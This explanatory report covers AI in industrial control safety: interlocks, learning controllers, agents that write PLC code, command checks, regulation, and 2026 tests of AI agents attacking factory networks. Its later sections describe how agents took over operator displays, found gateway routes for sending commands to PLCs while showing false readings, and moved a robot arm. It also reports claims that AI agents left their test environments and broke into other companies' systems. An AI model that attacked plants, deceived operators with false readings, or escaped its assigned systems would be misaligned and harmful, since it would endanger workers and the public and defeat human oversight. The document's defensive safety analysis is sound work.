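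Bypassing an interlock can greatly increase the risk of an accident. The interlock used in the earlier calculations, needed once in ten years, would allow about one accident in 2,360 years. If staff bypassed it for a tenth of the time, there would be about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century. This assumes that bypasses and dangerous events coincide only by chance. Staff tend to bypass an interlock while the machine is misbehaving, when the interlock is most likely to be needed, although they may also be watching the machine more closely.

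AI might also lead people to bypass interlocks through the advice it gives. In the German survey, 21 per cent of respondents said that manufacturers' staff had tampered with protective devices during commissioning or servicing. Several reported that fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a spare actuator, the part that makes a door switch register a closed door. An AI assistant that learned from service notes could pass on the same tricks. It could also wrongly blame repeated trips on a bad sensor, and a technician who trusted the diagnosis would feel justified in bridging that sensor. But an assistant could help by recording every bypass and reminding staff to remove it.

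The third route is the one AECL took. An owner whose AI system predicts faults well may decide that a separate interlock is not worth the money, or may not replace it when it wears out. This seems more reasonable the better the software performs, because an interlock that is rarely needed appears to do nothing.

Owners who count how often an interlock trips can treat an increase after a controller change as a software defect. They can then restore the old version and leave the interlock's limit unchanged.

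Under the lift rules, using the bypass switch also disables normal control, which suggests a further safeguard for other machines. A designer could wire a guard's bypass switch to disconnect the AI controller and leave only a slow mode in which the machine moves while a technician holds down a button. A fault in the learned model could not then affect the machine while the guard was bypassed. Workers are likely to use the switch instead of a piece of wire only if the slow mode lets them finish the job.

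## Control software that learns or rewrites itself

Control software can change between inspections, whereas a lift governor sealed by an inspector keeps the same trip speed until someone breaks the seal. An AI model may keep learning while it runs a machine, an AI agent may rewrite the machine's program, and a manufacturer may replace a device's software over the internet. How far each change reaches depends on whether the interlock contains a program and who can write to it.

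### What each kind of change can reach

A learned model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to its inputs. A model that keeps updating its weights in service may respond differently from day to day, but it gains no new outputs. For example, a model that can set a feed valve between 20 and 80 per cent open may learn to choose a worse position, but it cannot learn to operate a different valve.

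An agent that edits control programs can connect the controller to another valve, delete a range check or change how often the program runs, limited only by its tools and passwords. A remote firmware update can change how a device runs every program on it, and the people who wrote the update may never have seen the plant.

| Change | Hardwired interlock | Separate safety PLC | Control and safety in one device |
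|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates its weights | Changes how often the interlock trips, but not its limit | Same, unless the safety program takes a value from the model | Same, and a slow model may compete with the safety program for computing time |
| Agent edits programs | Can remove the software checks that act before the interlock | Can also rewrite the safety program if its workstation has access | Only passwords and access settings protect the safety program |
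| Remote update | Can change the drives and controllers around the interlock | Can change the safety PLC if its maker sends updates to it | Can change the software beneath both programs |

In the earlier example, a shutdown system trips at 100 bar in a vessel that normally runs at 80 bar. Suppose a learning controller raises the pressure to 95 bar because the process yields more there. A hardwired pressure switch still trips at 100 bar, but small disturbances now reach that limit, so trips become more frequent. A separate safety PLC behaves the same way if it stores the limit itself. But some safety programs use one limit for start-up and another for normal running. If the safety PLC gets the operating mode from the control system, a faulty model could select the looser limit without altering the safety program.

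When both programs run in one device, engineers rely on it to keep the programs' memory and computing time separate. If a model takes too long to calculate, the watchdog timer should stop the machine.

Remote updates can also create a common cause of failure across many sites. A fleet of 1,000 lifts with electronic governors, each needed once in ten years, would have 100 demands a year. At the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.00044 from the earlier example, a governor would fail to respond about once in 23 years. If a faulty update disabled every governor, all 100 demands a year would go unmet until someone noticed. Technicians could catch such a fault by updating ten lifts first and tripping the governor on each.

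### Agents that write controller code

Engineers already use language models to write PLC programs. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant they developed at the German research organisation Fraunhofer for a Mitsubishi Electric controller. Engineers first load the plant's signal list and labels, along with the controller's hardware configuration and existing programs. The assistant searches this material when it answers a question or drafts code.

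The assistant has four levels of access. At the advisory level, it only answers questions. At the code level, it displays a program in the chat when an engineer asks for one. The engineer has to start the compiler, which checks the program for errors, and has to confirm separately before the assistant loads anything onto the PLC.

Kersting and Benndorf tried the assistant on a small plant that sorts metal discs by colour. The signal list didn't describe the plant well enough, so they also had to tell the assistant where the disc magazines stood and which way the conveyor ran. In the exchange they published, the assistant correctly answered that the plant had no blue discs. It then wrote a new sorting sequence, which compiled, and the engineer loaded it and started the plant. They have not yet measured how well the assistant performs, and they note that a program that compiles doesn't necessarily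 work correctly.

Kersting and Benndorf cite an earlier system, Agents4PLC, that produced verifiable programs for 68 per cent of easy tasks and about 42 per cent of medium ones, in a set of only 23 tasks. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

The four levels rank actions by how directly they affect the plant but do not distinguish between programs, so a new sorting sequence and a change to a guard door's logic would need the same confirmation. Kersting and Benndorf describe no separate safety program for the sorting plant. In a plant with a safety PLC, the assistant could alter the safety program only if its tools could write to that PLC. An owner can prevent this by withholding the password for the safety project and keeping the PLC's key switch in the run position, provided the switch physically blocks writing.

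An engineer's confirmation protects the plant only if the engineer reads the code, and confirming can become as automatic as the Therac-25 operators' key press. The assistant could make the code easier to check by listing every output that the new program controls and the old one did not.

### A system that deploys its own programs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, propose removing the engineer from most of these steps. In their design, an agent reads a task description, generates a control program, tests it in simulation, deploys it and monitors the plant. When the requirements change, the agent writes a new version. It also learns from operating data and can develop new skills, so both the control program and the agent change over time.

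Liu and colleagues leave the motors under the control of deterministic logic instead of the agent. This logic always produces the same output from the same inputs and internal state, and they argue that using it keeps operation safe and predictable. Determinism makes a program easier to test, but it does not make the program safe, because a deterministic program could still start the conveyor every time the guard is open.

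The demonstration used three coloured lamps in place of a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. An agent based on the language model DeepSeek V4 wrote a sorting program and deployed it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer. When asked, it then changed the program to identify each product with a camera and a vision model. Neither task required human intervention after the request. Because no machinery moved, the test provides little evidence about safety on real equipment.

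Liu and colleagues list timing, verification and unreliable AI output as unsolved problems. They suggest translating each generated program into a mathematical model that a computer can check against timing limits and forbidden states. They describe no separate safety system. In a plant with one, each new control program could change how often and how fast the safety system had to act. Engineers would have to either limit the speed of the pressure vessel's feed valve in hardware or recalculate, for every new program, how quickly the controls could raise the pressure.

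One of the agent's planned skills is instructing an industrial robot to install and wire control equipment, which people do now. This could affect even a hardwired interlock, which is protected from software faults partly because software cannot move wires. An owner who used such a robot would have to keep it away from the safety circuits or have a person inspect them after each job.

### A simple controller that takes over

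One way to limit a learned controller is to pair it with a simpler one. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this arrangement, known as Simplex. The complicated controller runs the machine while a monitor checks at every step that the simple one could still bring it to safety. The monitor switches to the simple controller before that becomes impossible. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight controls had a backup based on the older 747's control laws.

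Suppose a learned controller drives a carriage towards the end of a track. Every 0.1 seconds it chooses a new acceleration of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and the simple controller can always brake at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s the carriage needs 1 m to stop. If the learned controller accelerates at the full rate for the next 0.1 seconds, the carriage covers 0.21 m, reaches 2.2 m/s and then needs 1.21 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to hand over to the simple controller while at least 1.42 m of track remains.

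The learned controller can change every night without weakening this protection, because the calculation already assumes that it makes the worst possible choice. The protection does depend on the brakes. If worn brakes slowed the carriage at only 1.5 m/s², it would need 1.82 m to stop and would overrun the track by 0.4 m.

The monitor and the simple controller in a Simplex arrangement are also programs, and they usually share a position sensor and a motor drive with the learned controller. A hardwired limit switch that applies a separate spring brake would need neither the sensor nor the drive. If the Simplex arrangement ran in a process plant's ordinary control system, a risk study could credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

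### Commands that are safe only in some states

Other designs check each command before it reaches the machine. The command alone is often not enough to judge whether it is safe. Running a machine at 100 revolutions per minute may be harmless when its light curtain is clear but dangerous when someone's arm is blocking the beam.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, built 15 pairs of test cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair used the same command, but the machine's state made it right to allow the command in one case and deny it in the other. The researchers asked four open language models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, whether to allow or deny each command.

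However capable it is, a model that receives only the command cannot distinguish the two cases in a pair. If it gives both the same answer, it gets exactly one right, and if it guesses, it gets one right on average. In the test, one model allowed every command and another denied every one. Adding the safety rules did not help any model distinguish the cases reliably.

When the researchers also supplied the machine's state, the four models answered 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs correctly. The model that scored 0 still denied 94 per cent of the commands. Even the best model got two pairs wrong with clean, complete and current data, which a real plant doesn't always provide. Larger models might do better.

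Filters that read only the text had similar trouble. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands the researchers had labelled harmless.

Telling a model to refuse unsafe requests helped only partly. In one test, a model that turns requests into controller changes received 87 requests to get round a protection. It proposed an action for 83 of them without the instruction and for 66 with it.

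A short program that directly applied the safety rules answered all 15 pairs correctly. The researchers had used the same rules to define the correct answers, so this result shows only that the rules and the state contained enough information to answer them. Taukoor and colleagues ran no commands on real or simulated equipment. They assume that the hardware interlocks work, and advise owners to keep them.

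Even a perfect command check acts only when a command arrives. If a machine starts on a valid command and someone reaches through the guarded opening five minutes later, there may be no new command to block. A hardwired light curtain still cuts the power because it monitors the opening continuously.

### Eleven interlocks beneath a language model

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested several command checks on a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps and eleven interlocks, six of which stop the whole plant.

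In the simulation, the interlocks use the true values, while the ordinary controls use measurements that may be wrong. In one fault, a sensor reads the reactor pressure 1.2 bar too low. The controls then regulate the pressure wrongly, but the high-pressure interlocks still act at the right point. Real safety sensors can also fail, so the simulated interlocks are more reliable than those in any real plant.

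A language model acts as the operator. It can change control loop targets and the production rate, start a standby pump, and request operations such as emergency cooling. It can't write directly to a valve, alter a trip limit or bypass an interlock, because its interface has no such commands. If the model's command conflicts with an interlock's, the interlock's takes priority.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without the language model, 18 ended in a plant stop. They then tested four models with no check on their commands beyond the valid format and range, and with four kinds of check:

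- A second call to the same language model reviews the proposal.
- A simulation predicts the next 30 minutes and compares the proposal with doing nothing.
- Written rules check the evidence, the model's authority and the operating procedure.
- The written rules and a simulation both have to accept the proposal.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the first row, the model could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it decided only when something new happened, such as an alarm.

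| Model | No check | Second call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All the models prevented some stops, mostly by starting a standby pump or reducing production. The checks made the most difference for the weakest model and for the one that kept intervening. Having a model review its own proposal was the least useful check, and in two of the five rows it led to more stops than no check. Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

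In one scenario, the drum that collects the distilled liquid was leaking. Without a simulation check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drew out more liquid. The command was valid and within its permitted range. The low-level interlock stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened. With the simulation check, the plant cut production and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

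A good check can reject a command that would empty the drum. A hardwired interlock can't do this, because its low-level switch acts only when the drum is nearly empty. However, the simulation check had an unusual advantage because it used an exact copy of the plant, including its hidden faults. A model of a real plant would be less accurate.

The test also paused the plant while the language model and the checks were working. The fastest fault, a failed pump, stops the plant about seven minutes after it begins. The monitoring software needs a minute or two to confirm a fault, and Mistral 7B with the simulation check then took almost seven minutes on average for each decision, so in a real plant its answer would often come too late.

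A plant stop usually means that an interlock has worked, so the results measure how often the safety system had to act, not how many accidents occurred. They suggest that a language model with limited powers can reduce the demands on a shutdown system when equipment has already failed. They do not show how many extra demands the model would cause in normal operation, because every scenario began with a fault.

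The agent could not correct some faults. When the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, no single permitted action that Vyas and Mercangöz tried kept the plant within its limits. The interlocks also depended on working valves. In one fault, the reactor's hydrogen vent could open only a fifth of the way, regardless of the signal from an interlock.

### Learned models inside the safety function

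So far the learned model has been outside the interlock, but some designers want to put one inside because simple sensors cannot recognise everything that matters. A light curtain, for example, stops a robot whether a pallet or a person crosses it, and needless stops encourage workers to bypass the curtain.

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by its relation to the safety function, from AI that is part of the function to AI separated well enough that it cannot affect the function. A middle group covers AI that affects the function indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act. An AI controller above a hardwired interlock usually belongs in this group.

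The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first with existing safety standards. The second needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. The report gives only guidance, but ISO and IEC have drafted a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose protective stop uses a learned model. A camera system detects people and estimates their distance from the robot. If someone is in the warning zone, the robot slows down, and if they come closer, it brakes to a stop and then loses power. Two small computers run the detection independently and monitor each other.

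Huang and colleagues aim for Category 3 and performance level d (PL d) in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849, but do not claim full certification. Under Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The system's longest delay between image and safety signal over 10,000 cycles was 58 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels about 12 cm. The system is designed to trigger an emergency stop if a result arrives too late. When the researchers made one computer's AI chip hang, the system detected the fault in 2 milliseconds. It took about 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A computer that has to restart needs about 40 seconds, during which the other works alone.

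These figures cover slow and broken computers, but the paper does not report how often the detector misses a person. If someone enters the danger zone once an hour, PL d would allow fewer than one miss in a million entries. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three million entries without a miss. The symmetrical design suggests that both computers run the same model on similar images. If so, the second computer would do little to reduce misses.

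A language model also had a part in the design, though it does not run while the robot is working. It helped to turn the text of ISO 13849 into a formula for the minimum distance between person and robot:

minimum distance = greatest closing speed × signal delay + 1.5 × robot's braking distance

A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 m takes half a second to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the closing speed is 3.6 m/s, and the formula gives 3.6 × 0.058 + 0.75 = 0.96 m. The two approach each other by 0.21 m during the signal delay. While the robot brakes, it moves another 0.5 m and the person walks 0.8 m. The total is 1.51 m, so the robot would hit the person. The formula counts the person's movement only during the signal delay and relies on the extra half of the braking distance to cover the rest. It therefore needs the verification that Huang and colleagues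 leave to engineers.

Using the same detector alongside a conventional protection would be safer. The learned model could slow the robot when it detects a person, and a light curtain nearer the robot could still cut the power if the model missed someone, so a miss would place a demand on the light curtain instead of causing an accident. The owner would lose some of the detector's benefit, because pallets crossing the light curtain would still stop the robot.

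### What the rules require

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. By safety they meant protection from physical harm. They named language models only as an example and did not make clear whether the advice also covers a small vision model like the one in the robot.

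The agencies are less strict about AI in ordinary control. They advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. The guidance, which is voluntary, also advises owners to decide in advance when to return to conventional automation and to include AI failures in their safety procedures.

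The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is binding and replaces a 2006 directive. Under its corrected 2023 text, it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. A learning controller may therefore adjust a robot's path, but not raise the speed threshold at which the safety system cuts the power if that could endanger someone.

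The regulation also requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. If a machine has such a system built in, the requirement covers only that system. Read literally, the phrase fits a model that keeps learning in service better than one that stopped learning before it left the factory, so manufacturers may disagree about whether the requirement covers a person detector that no longer learns.

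Other provisions cover programs that change after sale. The machine has to log each version of safety software loaded onto it and keep that record for five years after the upload. The log helps an inspector trace a remote update but does not prevent a bad one.

An owner who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A digital change can count as substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new danger or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls. If an AI agent rewrote a machine's control program, the machine's owner could therefore become legally responsible as a manufacturer, perhaps without noticing. Passenger lifts come under a separate 2014 directive, which applies the machinery rules to dangers it doesn't cover.

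## What AI agents have reached on industrial control networks

The language model that operated the simulated acetone plant had no command in its interface for acting on an interlock. On a real plant network, an AI agent may be able to send messages to any device it finds, and each device accepts or refuses them. In 2026 companies and government laboratories tested how far agents get on their own, and investigators examined a real intrusion in which the intruder used commercial AI models.

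### A test factory in Virginia

On 6 October 2026 the US consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of tests at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated testbed laid out like a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robot arm and the supervisory software operators use to monitor and control a plant.

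The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site. Booz Allen used two unnamed models from leading developers. It gave them the network boundaries and general instructions, but no program code or engineering documents. The models had to get a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or making anything move, and had to point out risks to safety-critical equipment.

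*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set for them. In one run, a model went from a breach at the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found a robot arm, gained administrator rights over it and moved it. Townsend also reports that the models adapted when something blocked them.

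In the test of the supervisory software, a model first altered a version of the operators' display that the control room was not using. When nothing changed on the screens, it found the live version and took over the whole display. It then found that the software's gateway, the computer that links it to the plant equipment, had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore have sent commands to those PLCs while showing the operators false readings.

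The model's own output included this possibility. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that the tests did not show false readings deceiving a real operator.

The models mostly used the devices' own commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main difference was speed, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. In the November attack on European supermarkets, managers were first warned about two hours after the attack began. An intruder who needed only 16 minutes would have finished before then, and only automatic protection could have acted in time.

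Eight successes out of eight would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the models succeed more than about 69 per cent of the time, even if the objectives were a random sample of everything an intruder might want to do. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the plant, so the sample was not random. As Eurasia Review points out, other researchers would have to repeat the tests to show how widely the results apply.

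Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its earlier report on AI attacks against ordinary computer networks, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), urges the United States to speed up its AI defences. The company launched a defensive product alongside that report, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. Booz Allen calls the industrial results preliminary and says the consequences in a real plant would depend on its layout, equipment and engineered safeguards, and on the intruder's access.

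### What held the models up

Firewalls, separation between network zones, and security software on individual computers delayed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. The models often got past these barriers by changing their method or finding another route. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom reports the number of failed attempts or how long each barrier delayed the models, so it is unclear which barrier an owner should strengthen first.

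A delay helps only if someone notices the intrusion and can respond. Infocom reports that the agents became harder to notice when they used trusted connections and the devices' own protocols. Booz Allen therefore recommends watching for changes to controllers and industrial functions as well as for suspicious traffic. It also advises owners to separate their networks more strictly, restrict remote access and remove default or reused passwords.

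Two of the barriers were in the industrial equipment itself. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, which could protect people if the controller ran a smoke fan or a heating network.

The other barrier was a local setting on a motor, which in one run blocked a remote command to start the motor. Many motors have a selector for local or remote control, and when it is set to local, the motor starts only from the controls beside it. A technician working on a conveyor can set the selector to local so that no one can start the conveyor from the control room.

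The protection this gives depends on how the selector works. If it is a physical switch that breaks the wire carrying the remote start signal, no message on the network can start the motor. If it is a value stored in the drive, anyone who can write to the drive may be able to change it back. The same distinction applies to a safety PLC's key switch. Neither account of the tests states which type of setting was used or whether the model found another way to start that motor.

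This was the closest the reported tests came to a hardwired barrier. The setting blocks commands from one source, but it is not an interlock because it does not detect danger and so would not stop a motor already running too fast.

The rule that a person had to approve each physical action also limited the models. An intruder would not follow it, but an owner could apply it to the plant's own AI agent. An instruction to the agent works only as long as the agent obeys, so the rule would be much stronger if the equipment enforced it, for instance through a button that someone has to press before the drive accepts a start command.

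Owners can also plant false signals in a network to steer attacking AI agents away from real systems, as Booz Allen's new product does. ExecutiveBiz reports that coordinated defences against AI cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 per cent in Booz Allen's own tests. That figure does not show whether decoys would work as well in a network of controllers and drives.

### Attack plans on paper

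Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment and power distribution. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study covered ten unnamed models and 16,980 tests. The tests were 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best from the United States succeeded in 5.2 per cent of attempts and the best from another country in 36.2 per cent. It is unclear from these scores alone whether a model lacked the knowledge or refused the request.

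Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish newspaper report based on an Axios article, gives a much lower figure, a full success rate of 17.9 to 31.9 per cent for the three best models. Neither newspaper explains how the two measures differ. Frenos said that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, so the higher figure may include plans that were sound in outline but incomplete.

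A test of this kind shows whether a model can put the steps of an attack in a sensible order when given the facts about the plant, but not whether it could find those facts or whether the equipment would accept its commands. Frenos said the study did not demonstrate that AI can pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

A written plan also cannot show whether an interlock would stop the attack. In the earlier example, a plan to burst the pressure vessel by opening its feed valve might look complete, but a separate shutdown valve in the plant would close at 100 bar. A fair test would have to include that valve. Neither newspaper mentions whether the simulated plants had shutdown systems.

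Yeniçağ notes that industrial control systems are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack can halt operations. A halt usually causes only lost production, but it can be dangerous if the process has no safe state.

### Government test ranges

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from testing AI models on a simulated company network that it had built without a deliberate weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrator control of the Windows computers in the company's research division in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

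Despite its name, the Zero Energy network represents a company doing commercial research, not a power plant. The result still matters to plants because many engineering workstations run Windows. If a plant's workstation took its logins from a network like this one, whoever gained administrator control of that network would also control the workstation. They could then reprogram the safety PLC if someone had left its key switch in the programming position, as happened in the Triton attack.

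The median successful run cost $168 and took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, nearly 60 times as long as the 16-minute run in Booz Allen's test factory, where default passwords opened some of the devices. The two tests had different goals and may have used different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the target's defences matter a great deal.

The institute also listed reasons why a real company might be harder to attack. It had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and the network had no security staff to respond. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

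*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (U.S. Department of Energy, July 2026) describes Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as a testbed for power systems and industrial equipment. The announcement explains two test methods but gives no results. In the first, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the model's instructions, its tools or the plant it faces. In the second, they make a task harder until the model fails.

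Those methods could show which safeguards stop an agent and which only slow it, a question the Booz Allen tests left open. Researchers could run the same attack against the same plant several times, first removing the default passwords, then adding a physical local-control switch, then adding a separate shutdown system.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which provided industrial equipment for more realistic tests. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that other researchers tested Claude on equipment found in water utilities and found that it could help attackers develop strategies against the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) these utilities use. These were ordinary controllers, whose failures a separate interlock is meant to guard against.

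### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The industrial security company Dragos examined the intrusion at one of the victims, Monterrey's municipal water utility.

The intruder was searching the utility's office network for data. According to Help Net Security, Claude identified an industrial gateway there as a valuable target, and the intruder told it to attack. Claude's login attempts failed because the utility's passwords were good enough. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

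Dragos concluded that the AI had not created a new method of attack but had reduced the time and expertise needed to find a target and plan an approach. Help Net Security goes further and argues that the model supplied the knowledge of industrial equipment that most attackers lack. It contrasts the case with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, whose makers never finished the function meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure.

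The comparison is limited because recognising an industrial gateway takes much less knowledge than predicting which valve positions would damage a plant, and the Monterrey intrusion never got far enough to test the second skill. The intrusion does show that an intruder with no stated interest in machinery may become interested when a model points some out.

People have done more damage than this in attacks that nobody has publicly linked to AI. In the six months before the Booz Allen report, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

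Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments in 2026 and broke into other companies' systems without an intruder's help, so a plant owner cannot assume that an AI controller will keep to its assigned equipment. The guidance from CISA and its partners lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of using AI in plants. Eurasia Review recommends limits that the agent cannot reconfigure or get around by persuasion, and a way for operators to withdraw its access without causing a dangerous shutdown.

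### How close the agents came to an interlock

Neither account of the Booz Allen tests reports an attempt to defeat a hardwired interlock or a dedicated safety PLC. The models came across two kinds of programmable protection, including a protective relay, which opens a circuit breaker when it detects an electrical fault. A model flagged the relay as safety-critical and worked out a possible network route to it that, under the right conditions, could have let an intruder take control of it. Neither account reports that the model tried this.

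Before moving the robot arm, the agent mapped its protection zones and motion limits. In many robots these are settings that a safety program enforces, so an agent with administrator rights might be able to change them. The accounts mention only the mapping and a controlled movement, not any change to these settings. A cell-door switch wired to cut the arm's power would not depend on them.

| Layer | What AI models reached in the Booz Allen tests | What the accounts leave open |
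|---|---|---|
| Operator screens | Took over the control room's display | Whether false readings would deceive operators |
| Ordinary controllers and drives | Moved a robot arm and found open connections to every PLC they had identified | What harmful commands would have done to the equipment |
| Programmable safety devices | Found a possible route to a protective relay and mapped the arm's protection zones | Whether they could have disabled either protection |
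| Hardwired devices | No reported test | Whether any were fitted |

An intruder who controls the first two layers removes much of a plant's normal protection without touching an interlock. Suppose an agent controls both the feed valve and the operators' screens in the pressure-vessel example. It opens the valve while the screens still show 80 bar. The operators see no reason to act, so the shutdown system has to stop the pressure rise alone. If that system has the same probability of failure as the interlock in the earlier calculations, it would fail in about one in 230 such attacks, leaving only the relief valve.

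Booz Allen's models often overcame an obstacle by trying something else. That would help much less against a hardwired pressure switch, because no message on the network can change it. The agent could only raise the pressure again, and a switch that worked a few minutes earlier would almost certainly work again. If someone must reset the plant by hand after each trip, as with the emergency-stop circuit described earlier, the agent could not try again until they did.

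Staff might still help the agent by mistake. If the plant keeps shutting down while every screen shows normal pressure, they may conclude that the pressure switch is faulty and bridge it to restart production, which would remove the one protection the agent could not reach. A mechanical pressure gauge on the vessel would let them check the screens against a reading that no program can alter.
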